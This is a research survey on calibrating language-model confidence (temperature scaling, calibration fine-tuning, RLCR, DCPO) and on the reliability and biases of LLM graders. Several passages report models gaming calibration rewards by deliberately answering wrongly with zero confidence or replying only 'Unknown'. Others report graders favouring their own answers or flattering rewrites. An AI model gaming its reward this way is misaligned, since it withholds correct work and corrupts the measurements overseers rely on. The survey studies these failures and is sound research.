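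To make use of the other questions, Luo and colleagues looked at how the models arrive at their answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and applying its output step early gives a provisional prediction from each layer. When the two models agreed on an answer, their provisional predictions were similar throughout, and the post-trained model was just more confident at the end. When they disagreed, their predictions split sharply at an intermediate layer. The researchers measured how evenly the support for the chosen answer was spread across the layers from that point on. In the post-trained model, very high confidence tended to go with unusually uneven support.

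The method, Dual-Align, picks the temperature that brings both the final probabilities and this spread closer to the base model's. The table shows the ECE on MMLU.

| Post-trained model | No correction | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

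The last column shows roughly the best result that any single temperature can achieve, and Dual-Align came close to it without labels. Dual-Align helped less with Qwen2.5 32B, where ECE fell only from 0.113 to 0.092. For Llama, matching the final probabilities on all questions hardly helped, leaving ECE at 0.103. Measuring the spread from a fixed point three-quarters of the way through the network worked about as well as finding the split for each question, so a simpler version may be enough.

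The developer needs the internal states of both models to choose the temperature, but afterward needs only the resulting number. The method also depends on the base model being well calibrated on the questions asked. For open-ended questions, Luo and colleagues had the model write an answer and then judge whether it was true. They calibrated the probability of "true", which lowered the ECE on TruthfulQA.

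### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, changed the model itself. They blame its overconfidence on "preference collapse", in which preference training pushes the probability of the preferred answer above the share of people who prefer it. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model then puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

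Their basic remedy is to fine-tune the model on exam questions with the loss

−log π(y|x)

where x is the question with its options and y is the correct letter. This loss punishes confident errors heavily. If the model gives a wrong letter 99% and splits the rest among the other three, the loss is 5.7. If it gives the wrong letter 70%, the loss is 2.3. As the experiments described earlier also found, supervised fine-tuning tends to improve calibration when the training questions resemble the test.

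A second version also trains the model to predict the text of the question:

−[ log π(y|x) + Σ log π(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}) ]

This raised accuracy much further but left the model poorly calibrated, so the researchers added a calibration term. During training, they repeatedly sorted the questions into bins by the model's confidence and calculated its accuracy in each bin. The term then pulled the model's confidence toward that accuracy. For example, if the model got 70% of the questions right in the 90% to 100% bin, the target confidence for those answers was 70%. Used alone, the term drove the model to random guessing, with an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero and an accuracy of 25%.

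To explain why only the second version needs this term, Xiao and colleagues define a critical accuracy, the highest that a model of a given kind can reach with an ECE of zero. Models below it are in the "calibratable" regime and can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy, while those above it are in the "non-calibratable" regime and must retain some calibration error. They prove that for any accuracy there is a model whose ECE is at most twice the distance between that accuracy and the critical accuracy. If the critical accuracy is 60%, for example, a model with 65% accuracy could have an ECE of 0.10 or less.

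The two regimes exist by definition, and Xiao and colleagues say that finding the threshold for a real network is an open problem. High accuracy is also mathematically compatible with perfect calibration, since any model can reach an ECE of zero by using its overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. The regimes are therefore better seen as describing the trade-off the researchers met in training than as explaining it.

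They tested the method on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 3,000 training questions from MMLU and two other tests. The table shows the results for the Tülu version of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 further questions from the same tests and on ARC-Challenge, a science test not used in training.

| Version | ECE, same tests | Accuracy, same tests | ECE, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
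| After DPO | 0.195 | 62.3% | 0.121 | 78.1% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 62.3% | 0.068 | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning, basic version | 0.024 | 64.1% | 0.069 | 80.0% |
| Fine-tuning, second version | 0.090 | 83.4% | 0.081 | 79.9% |

On the familiar tests, the basic version had a lower ECE than temperature scaling for all four models. On ARC, it was clearly better for two models, tied for Tülu and worse for Vicuna. The second version's large gain in accuracy also mostly disappeared on ARC. If a developer expects unfamiliar questions, temperature scaling may work about as well with much less effort.

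The fine-tuning did not undo the benefits of preference training. Tülu scored 44.6 on Arena-Hard before the basic version of the fine-tuning and 45.0 after it. However, all the calibration tests were multiple-choice, and Xiao and colleagues leave free-form answers to future work.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favors guessing

Temperature scaling and fine-tuning repair calibration after training has damaged it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the way developers score their models is part of the problem. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement, such as an invented birthday.

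Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that has probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average by answering. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, raises the expected score. A model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who choose training methods by test scores will tend to choose methods that encourage guessing.

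Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine scored answers as right or wrong, with no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers with a rubric, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, even a well-calibrated base model must produce some false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model with little information about a date spreads its probability over many dates, so whichever one it writes is probably false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, points out that accuracy can never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. A model can still avoid hallucinating by declining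 to answer.

The proposed remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3). A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while a model with a 60% chance loses 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in Artificial Analysis' net score, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

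Earlier versions of the SAT already penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues' main addition is to state the confidence threshold t openly. Without a stated threshold, no single policy is best, because declining more often scores better when the penalty is high and answering more often scores better when it is low. When the threshold is stated, evaluators can repeat the same questions at several values of t and check whether the model declines when it should, which the researchers call "behavioral calibration". The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number, so the method can also apply to questions whose answers can be worded in many ways.

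They want existing benchmarks to adopt the penalty, because a separate hallucination test would have little effect while dozens of others reward guessing. They published a version of the argument in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The argument shows that guessing gets the highest score, but not how much of current models' guessing comes from this incentive. The guessing rates reported earlier vary widely, which suggests that developers can limit guessing even while most tests reward it.

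### Overconfidence after RLVR

RLVR usually applies the same right-or-wrong scoring during training. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by training Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO, with its long reasoning mode switched off. On the 2024 AIME competition, the model's average token confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its accuracy rose from 27.5% to only 42.5%. Its confidence also varied less between answers, which made it less useful for telling good answers from bad ones.

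Because higher accuracy alone can lower ECE, the researchers also used positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. The table gives averages over five math tests.

| Confidence signal | ECE before | ECE after | PCE before | PCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| Stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 | 0.426 | 0.363 |

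RLVR made token confidence more excessive as measured by PCE, but stated confidence improved on both PCE and ECE. By the paper's formula, PCE can't exceed ECE, yet it often does in the results, probably because the researchers averaged over only the overconfident bins. If so, the rise in PCE from 0.312 to 0.362 means that overconfident answers became more overconfident, but not necessarily more common.

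The finding that RLVR worsens overconfidence is therefore well supported for token confidence on hard math problems, but it doesn't hold for every signal.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A more direct remedy is to have the model state its confidence and make the reward depend on it. The reward should be highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Scores with this property, such as the Brier score, are called proper scoring rules.

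*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used another scoring rule, the logarithmic score. If the model states confidence q, the reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of −0.67, while stating 0.9 gives −0.98. Stating 1 would risk an infinite penalty, so the researchers limited how extreme the confidence could be when calculating the reward.

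Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with PPO on trivia questions. The model first wrote an answer, which training treated as fixed, and was rewarded only for the confidence it then stated, a whole number from 0 to 10. Before training, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.346. The PPO-M and PPO-C rewards described earlier made little difference in this test, with ECEs of 0.326 and 0.361, while estimating confidence from agreement among repeated samples gave an ECE of 0.113. They report that their method improved calibration substantially and that the improvement carried over to common-sense and medical questions, which were not part of the training.

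Keeping the answer fixed prevents a model from getting a perfect calibration score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* shows that this shortcut occurs in practice. When the researchers trained both the answers and the confidence of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a proper scoring rule alone, its accuracy on easy math problems was below 0.1%, compared with 95% for a model trained only for correctness.

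Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solved the problem by adding a reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at confidence 0.6 earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and a wrong one earns −0.36. If the true chance is 0.6, the average is 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. Stating a confidence of 1.0 earns 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, or 0.20 on average. Exaggerating therefore costs 0.16.

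More generally, if an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This grows with p, so the model also gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.09, and a deliberate error with zero confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues proved that any bounded proper scoring rule can replace the Brier score if the correctness reward is large enough. The plain logarithmic score doesn't qualify because its penalties are unbounded.

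This reward is closely related to Kalai's penalty. Imagine a series of quizzes, one for every threshold t from 0 to 1. A model that states confidence q answers all the quizzes with thresholds below q and declines the rest. If each quiz has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns a total of

∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − q)²

and a wrong answer earns

−∫₀^q 2(1 − t) × t/(1 − t) dt = −q²

These are exactly the RLCR rewards. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* proves that other weightings of the quizzes also produce rewards that favor both accuracy and calibration.

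Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, with GRPO. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence score. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many questions uncertain. They also tested the model on six tasks it had not trained on, from trivia to graduate-level science.

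| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly matched RLVR's accuracy on HotpotQA and was far better calibrated. But the plain RLVR model is a weak comparison because its training did not involve stated confidence. The separate confidence model, a second 7-billion-parameter network trained to predict whether the answers were right, is a fairer comparison. RLCR's ECE was only slightly lower than that model's, but RLCR needed just one model and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the new tasks (AUROC of 0.68 versus 0.58).

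Most of the improvement came from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the length of its answers by more than half. A developer who wants short answers can therefore keep most of the improvement in calibration.

When the training data was math problems instead, RLCR gave an ECE of 0.10 on math tests, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, with almost the same accuracy. On other tasks, its ECE was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for RLVR, but its accuracy was slightly lower (50.9% versus 52.5%). A version first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on these other tasks fell to 43.8%.

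An ECE above 0.2 on unfamiliar tasks is still poor. On some of these tasks, the model also gave high confidence to several contradictory answers in different attempts, so their probabilities added up to more than 1. Even so, when the researchers sampled many answers and weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence, accuracy was higher than with an ordinary majority vote.

### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

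In theory, a model loses no accuracy under the RLCR reward. Ma and colleagues argued in March 2026 that accuracy and calibration can still conflict during training. If a model is more confident on average in its right answers than in its wrong ones, making right answers more common also raises its average confidence. But if the model is already overconfident, calibrating it requires lowering that average.

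However, the calculation treats accuracy as fixed. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 0.9 confidence on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 too high. If training raises its accuracy to 60%, its average confidence rises to 0.86, which is only 0.26 too high. Higher accuracy can therefore improve calibration even when confidence rises, so the argument doesn't show that a conflict is unavoidable.

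Ma and colleagues also compared the methods on Qwen3-8B. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward affects only the tokens for that part. The table gives accuracy, with the average ECE in the last row. Asking the GRPO model to state its confidence changed its accuracy, so the table shows its results with and without that request.

| Test | GRPO | GRPO, stating confidence | RLCR | DCPO |
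|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Average of five tests | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Average ECE | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |

RLCR scored 3.9 points lower on average than plain GRPO, but only 0.9 points lower than GRPO with stated confidence. The loss was concentrated in the two small AIME tests. RLCR also did worse on difficult programming problems, scoring 26.7% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 32.0% for GRPO. The evidence that RLCR lowers performance is therefore strongest on hard problems. Removing DCPO's separation of the rewards lowered its accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and doubled its ECE, which suggests that the separation helps.

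DCPO's confidence reward is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. If the target were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%, because the average distance would be 0.4, compared with 0.48 for stating 60%. To reduce this problem, Ma and colleagues set the target to a mix of each answer's result and the model's success rate over eight attempts at the same question. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* (July 2026) argues that the reward is still not a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't guarantee an incentive for good calibration.

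The July paper found little conflict between accuracy and calibration under the RLCR reward. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on four datasets stayed within about two points of what training for correctness alone achieved. Doubling the weight of the Brier score reduced accuracy much more. An honest answer with probability p of being correct then earns an average reward of 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model earns more by deliberately answering wrongly and stating zero confidence. In the version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, accuracy on the hardest questions fell from 21.0% to 9.6%. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, it fell to almost zero, and by the end of training the model sometimes replied only "Unknown".

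A reward that is sound in theory can still train a model badly. One of the paper's other rewards gives no incentive for deliberate errors, but a model trained with it scored only 33.1% on the easier DeepMath problems, compared with 53.1% when trained for correctness alone. These experiments used different models and training settings from Ma's, so they don't directly contradict the larger losses in the March paper. Together, the results suggest that the conflict comes from imperfect training and poorly chosen weights rather than from the two goals themselves. Separate rewards are a sensible precaution, especially on hard problems.

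### The need for a correctness label

All these rewards require a way to mark each answer right or wrong. Damani and colleagues used exact matches for HotpotQA and a checking program for math. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as right if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. Most requests to an assistant, such as for a letter or an explanation, have no reference answer.

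Errors in the labels also affect the confidence a model learns. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the checker rejects all of its wrong answers but also a tenth of its right ones. The model then earns the highest reward by stating 72% confidence, because the checker accepts 72% of its answers. If another language model supplies the labels, the trained model learns to predict that grader's labels, including the mistaken ones.

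Long answers can be partly right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* describes an extension in which the model states a confidence for each sentence and receives a logarithmic reward for each, but a grader still has to judge whether each sentence is true. This method works only for factual claims. For an essay that deserves 6 out of 10, a probability of being correct is meaningless, so the grader would need to express uncertainty about the grade instead.

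## How a language model grades open-ended work

When no program can check a piece of work, developers often have a language model grade it. The grader, also called an LLM judge, is usually an ordinary assistant model with a grading prompt.

### One grading call

The prompt contains the task, the work to be graded and the criteria. It may also include a reference answer, a rubric or a few examples graded by people. It specifies whether the model should reason in writing first and how to format the score so that software can find it. For example, one prompt in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) has the model check an answer against each formatting instruction, ignore the answer's length and give a score from 1 to 7.

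Suppose the task is to explain to a general reader why the Moon has phases. The answer is: "The Moon reflects sunlight. As it circles the Earth, our planet's shadow covers more or less of it, so its shape seems to change." An invented rubric and a grader's output might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Grader's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the Moon reflects sunlight | 2 | Met | First sentence |
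| Explains that we see a changing share of the sunlit half | 3 | Not met | Describes a shadow instead |
| Blames the Earth's shadow | −2 | Met | "our planet's shadow covers more or less of it" |
| Uses words that a general reader knows | 1 | Met | No technical terms |

A program then adds up the points to get 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 out of 6. A grader asked for one overall score would itself have to weigh the clear style against the wrong explanation.

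A reference answer helps when the work itself might mislead the grader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on comparing answers to ten math questions, with each pair shown in both orders. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve some of these problems by itself, but the answers it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the errors to 6. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate call and the researchers put that solution in the prompt as a reference, the errors fell to 3.

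Software can read the score from the grader's text or average the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. Suppose a grader gives a 4 a probability of 0.1, a 5 a probability of 0.6 and a 6 a probability of 0.3. The average is 5.2. For another answer, the probabilities of 4 and 6 are swapped, and the average is 4.8. Both answers would get a 5 in the text, so only the averages show the difference. Averaging works only if the developer provides token probabilities, and it adds little if post-training has pushed nearly all the probability onto one score.

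### Single scores, comparisons and criteria

Scoring answers one at a time takes one call per answer. In pairwise grading, the model compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Eight answers form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 calls.

Zheng and colleagues expected single scores to miss small differences and to vary more from one grader to another. The second problem appeared in *Damage Predicts Recovery*, a 2026 study of compressed financial models. Scores rose by 4 to 15 points when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced DeepSeek as the grader, but every significant comparison kept its direction. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable.

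Irrelevant differences between answers affect pairwise grading more than scoring each answer separately. Tripathi and colleagues had four open models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without improving it. The pairwise verdict flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scoring.

Single scores may be steadier partly because they are coarse, which also makes them little help in choosing between good answers. In another of the study's tests, both answers followed every instruction, so a tie was correct. Single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while pairwise graders declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time.

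Grading each criterion separately shows where an answer lost points and lets a program apply each criterion's weight. However, anything missing from the rubric doesn't affect the score.

### MT-Bench

Model grading became popular after Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human graders in 2023. Six models answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, which cover writing, math, coding and other subjects. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared pairs of answers. The table shows how often two graders agreed on answers to the first part:

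| | Ties excluded | Ties included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The well-known 85% agreement figure excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers switched places, which together made up more than a third of the votes. Agreement was nearly 100% when the two models being compared were very unequal but only about 70% when they were closely matched, which is when a comparison is hardest to settle without GPT-4.

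### Graders in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders, including several leading models from early 2026. Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

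On MT-Bench, the graders matched human verdicts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of almost 0.8 if chance agreement were one-third. Ties probably contribute too, since the percentages exclude pairs that people called a tie, kappa apparently includes them, and graders and people disagree most on ties.

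The 2023 figures support this reading. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66% of the time, a kappa of about 0.49, and two people agreed with each other 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45. By this rough comparison, the graders of 2026 match human preferences on MT-Bench no better than GPT-4 did. They may have little room to improve, since people disagree with each other so often.

Graders have improved greatly at comparing pairs of answers in which one is objectively right. *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced a test made of such pairs, on which a GPT-4o grader scored 56.6%, close to guessing. In the 2026 study, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, with a kappa of 0.88, although the two studies used different procedures. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but stayed near 0.45 on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues switched off built-in reasoning, so these graders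 might do better in normal use.

Good results on one test don't guarantee good results on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but close to last on JudgeBench. A developer therefore needs to test a grader on the kind of work it will grade.

### With and without a right answer

Grading is most reliable when the grader only has to check a short factual answer against a reference. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash marked answers to math, trivia and reading questions. Two people marked 400 of the same answers without seeing the model's marks. Kappa was 0.97 between the model and one person, 0.93 between the model and the other, and 0.95 between the two people. In a similar check of 100 answers, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human marks 95% of the time.

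Open-ended work is harder to grade, but model graders can still agree closely with people if the criteria are clear. *ELBench* (2026) used language models to grade educational material written by other models. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which counts large disagreements more than small ones. QWK was 0.83 between the model grader and human scorers, compared with 0.86 between the humans themselves. This grader was the best of five candidates, so its score may slightly overstate how well it agrees with people.

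*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that model graders agreed with one another more closely than with people. A developer who checks a grader only against other models can therefore overestimate how well it matches human judgment.

### Order and repetition

Many graders change their verdict when two answers switch places. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5, which are harder to judge consistently than answers that clearly differ in quality. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude v1 did so only 24% of the time.

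Norman and colleagues measured how far each grader's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The difference was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A grader with a small average difference can still reverse individual verdicts, because reversals toward the first answer and reversals toward the second cancel out. The median grader reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench.

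The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the cost and records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order. In the 2023 study, adding three graded examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive.

Repeating the same call doesn't reveal order bias, because the grader can make the same mistake each time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability in the 2026 study, at 0.992, but also the largest order bias. Repetition matters more when the model samples its output randomly. According to earlier work that Norman and colleagues cite, graders repeat their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% at a temperature of 1.

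### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether models prefer longer answers when grading. They took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the same list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

Newer results conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, at most 0.011 for any of their 21 graders. Even fair graders would probably show a higher correlation, because better answers are often longer. The calculation may explain the low figure. *Judging the Judges* (2026) stresses that researchers must match each verdict to the longer answer, not to its position in the prompt. With verdicts matched this way, most of its five graders favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. All five usually recognized that the longer answer was better when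 the shorter one had been cut off.

Longer answers also ranked higher in a test on medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians and then ranked all eight answers to each. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average, after adjusting for the question, the grader, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. Longer medical answers may be more complete, so this doesn't prove bias.

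Tripathi and colleagues told their graders to ignore length, but wordier rewrites still changed about 35% of verdicts when the graders compared answers in pairs. When the graders scored each answer separately, the figure fell to about 9%.

### The grader's own answers

In the same medical test, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders were not told which model had written each answer. Showing them the names reduced the effect by only 0.09 places, and without the rubric, the effect was 1.26 places.

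A model could rank its own answers higher without grading unfairly. If it judges a treatment to be right, it will both recommend that treatment and give credit to answers that recommend it. Ansari and colleagues compared the models only with one another, and their physician review is unfinished, so the study can't show which rankings were wrong.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check. They divided the rate at which a grader passed its own failing work by the rate at which it passed failing work from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the instruction-following test IFEval, most of the twelve ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were statistically significant. The effect was often larger on programming problems, where GPT-5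 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models.

The problem is smaller than that ratio suggests, because GPT-5's verdicts on code were 97% accurate overall. A model that overlooks a bug while writing a program is also likely to overlook it while grading. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tried to separate such errors from real favoritism by using models of similar ability as a baseline. This removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, a set of math problems. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, though, 7 of 11 models still significantly favored their own answers.

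Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference also depends on the grading format. Pairwise grading showed by far the most, while single scores and rubrics showed lower levels, similar to each other. On HealthBench, a medical test with human-written criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that subtract points, like the earlier one about the Earth's shadow, were especially vulnerable.

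Making answers sound alike reduces a grader's bias toward its own. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, which cut one model's excess preference for its own answers from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a different family than the models it grades.

### Bunched scores and changes to the prompt

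Graders often use only part of the scale. In the medical test, the weakest model placed seventh out of eight on average but earned 16.4 of 25 rubric points, while the strongest earned 23.1. The rankings separated the models more clearly than the scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that one grader, Mistral Small 24B, gave a score of 4 more often than people did. This evidence is weak because scores also cluster when the work is of similar quality. Ranking the responses, or averaging the possible scores weighted by their token probabilities, can recover some of the lost detail.

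That paper also reports that small changes to the prompt shifted the scores of every grader it tested, though stronger models were usually less affected. When Ansari and colleagues removed their rubric, the graders put the same answer first 87% of the time and ordered 92% of pairs the same way, but only 16% of the full rankings stayed identical. A new prompt is therefore unlikely to change a clear winner but can easily reorder answers of similar quality.

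Examples in the prompt can improve a grader's agreement with human labels, but not reliably. In a preliminary test with 44 cases, *Who judges the judges?* (2026) gave four small graders five examples per criterion. Agreement rose by 5 to 12 percentage points for three of them but not for the fourth.

### Panels of graders

A panel of graders can reduce biases that its members don't share. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families lowered self-preference on IFEval and was at least as accurate as its members, although some bias remained.

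Using a panel of language models does little to correct errors the models share, because votes that tend to be wrong together contain much less information than independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a panel of three language models with the best single grader on each dataset. The panel almost never did better and trailed by up to 12.8 percentage points. This comparison favors the single grader, because the researchers picked it using the same data. But on the 92 HealthBench items where one specialized grading model was wrong, the three language models repeated its error in 56% of their verdicts, about twice the baseline rate.

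### Whether a grader knows when it is wrong

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that graders' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. If their confidence were well calibrated, people could review only the cases where a grader was unsure.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared three ways of estimating confidence in pairwise verdicts. They asked the grader for its confidence, measured agreement among ten repeated verdicts, and trained a probe. The probe is a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal state whether its verdict is right. It learns from comparisons with known answers, using the Brier score as its loss. The table gives the ECE:

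| Test and grader | Stated confidence | Ten verdicts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness, Llama 70B | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 |
| PPE Correctness, Qwen 32B | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| JudgeBench, Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench, Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench, Llama 70B | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| RewardBench, Qwen 32B | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes did best on JudgeBench, even though they were trained only on PPE data. On the easier RewardBench, their confidence estimates were too low. Stated confidence looks good there because the graders were usually right, so high confidence was usually justified. The model's internal state evidently contains information about errors that its stated confidence doesn't convey, but using a probe requires access to the model's internals.

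These tests had a known better answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers have not agreed on how to define correctness or confidence for open-ended work. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models rate texts for 14 qualities, including politeness and emotion, and estimate the chance that each rating was correct. They counted a rating as correct if it fell within a set distance of the human rating, such as 10 points on a 100-point scale.

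The graders' stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.34 and 0.54. GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated best with people's, at 0.61, but its ECE was 0.47. A grader can therefore be good at ordering texts even when its stated confidence is a poor guide to how accurate its scores are.

The researchers also showed how this can distort a result. They used GPT-5-nano to rate whether sentences from Federal Reserve minutes favored higher or lower interest rates, then estimated how the Fed's stance changed with inflation. Human labels gave a slope of 0.086, and the model's ratings gave 0.048. Keeping only ratings with a stated confidence above 90, which was meant to remove bad data, lowered the slope to 0.026, further from the estimate based on human labels.

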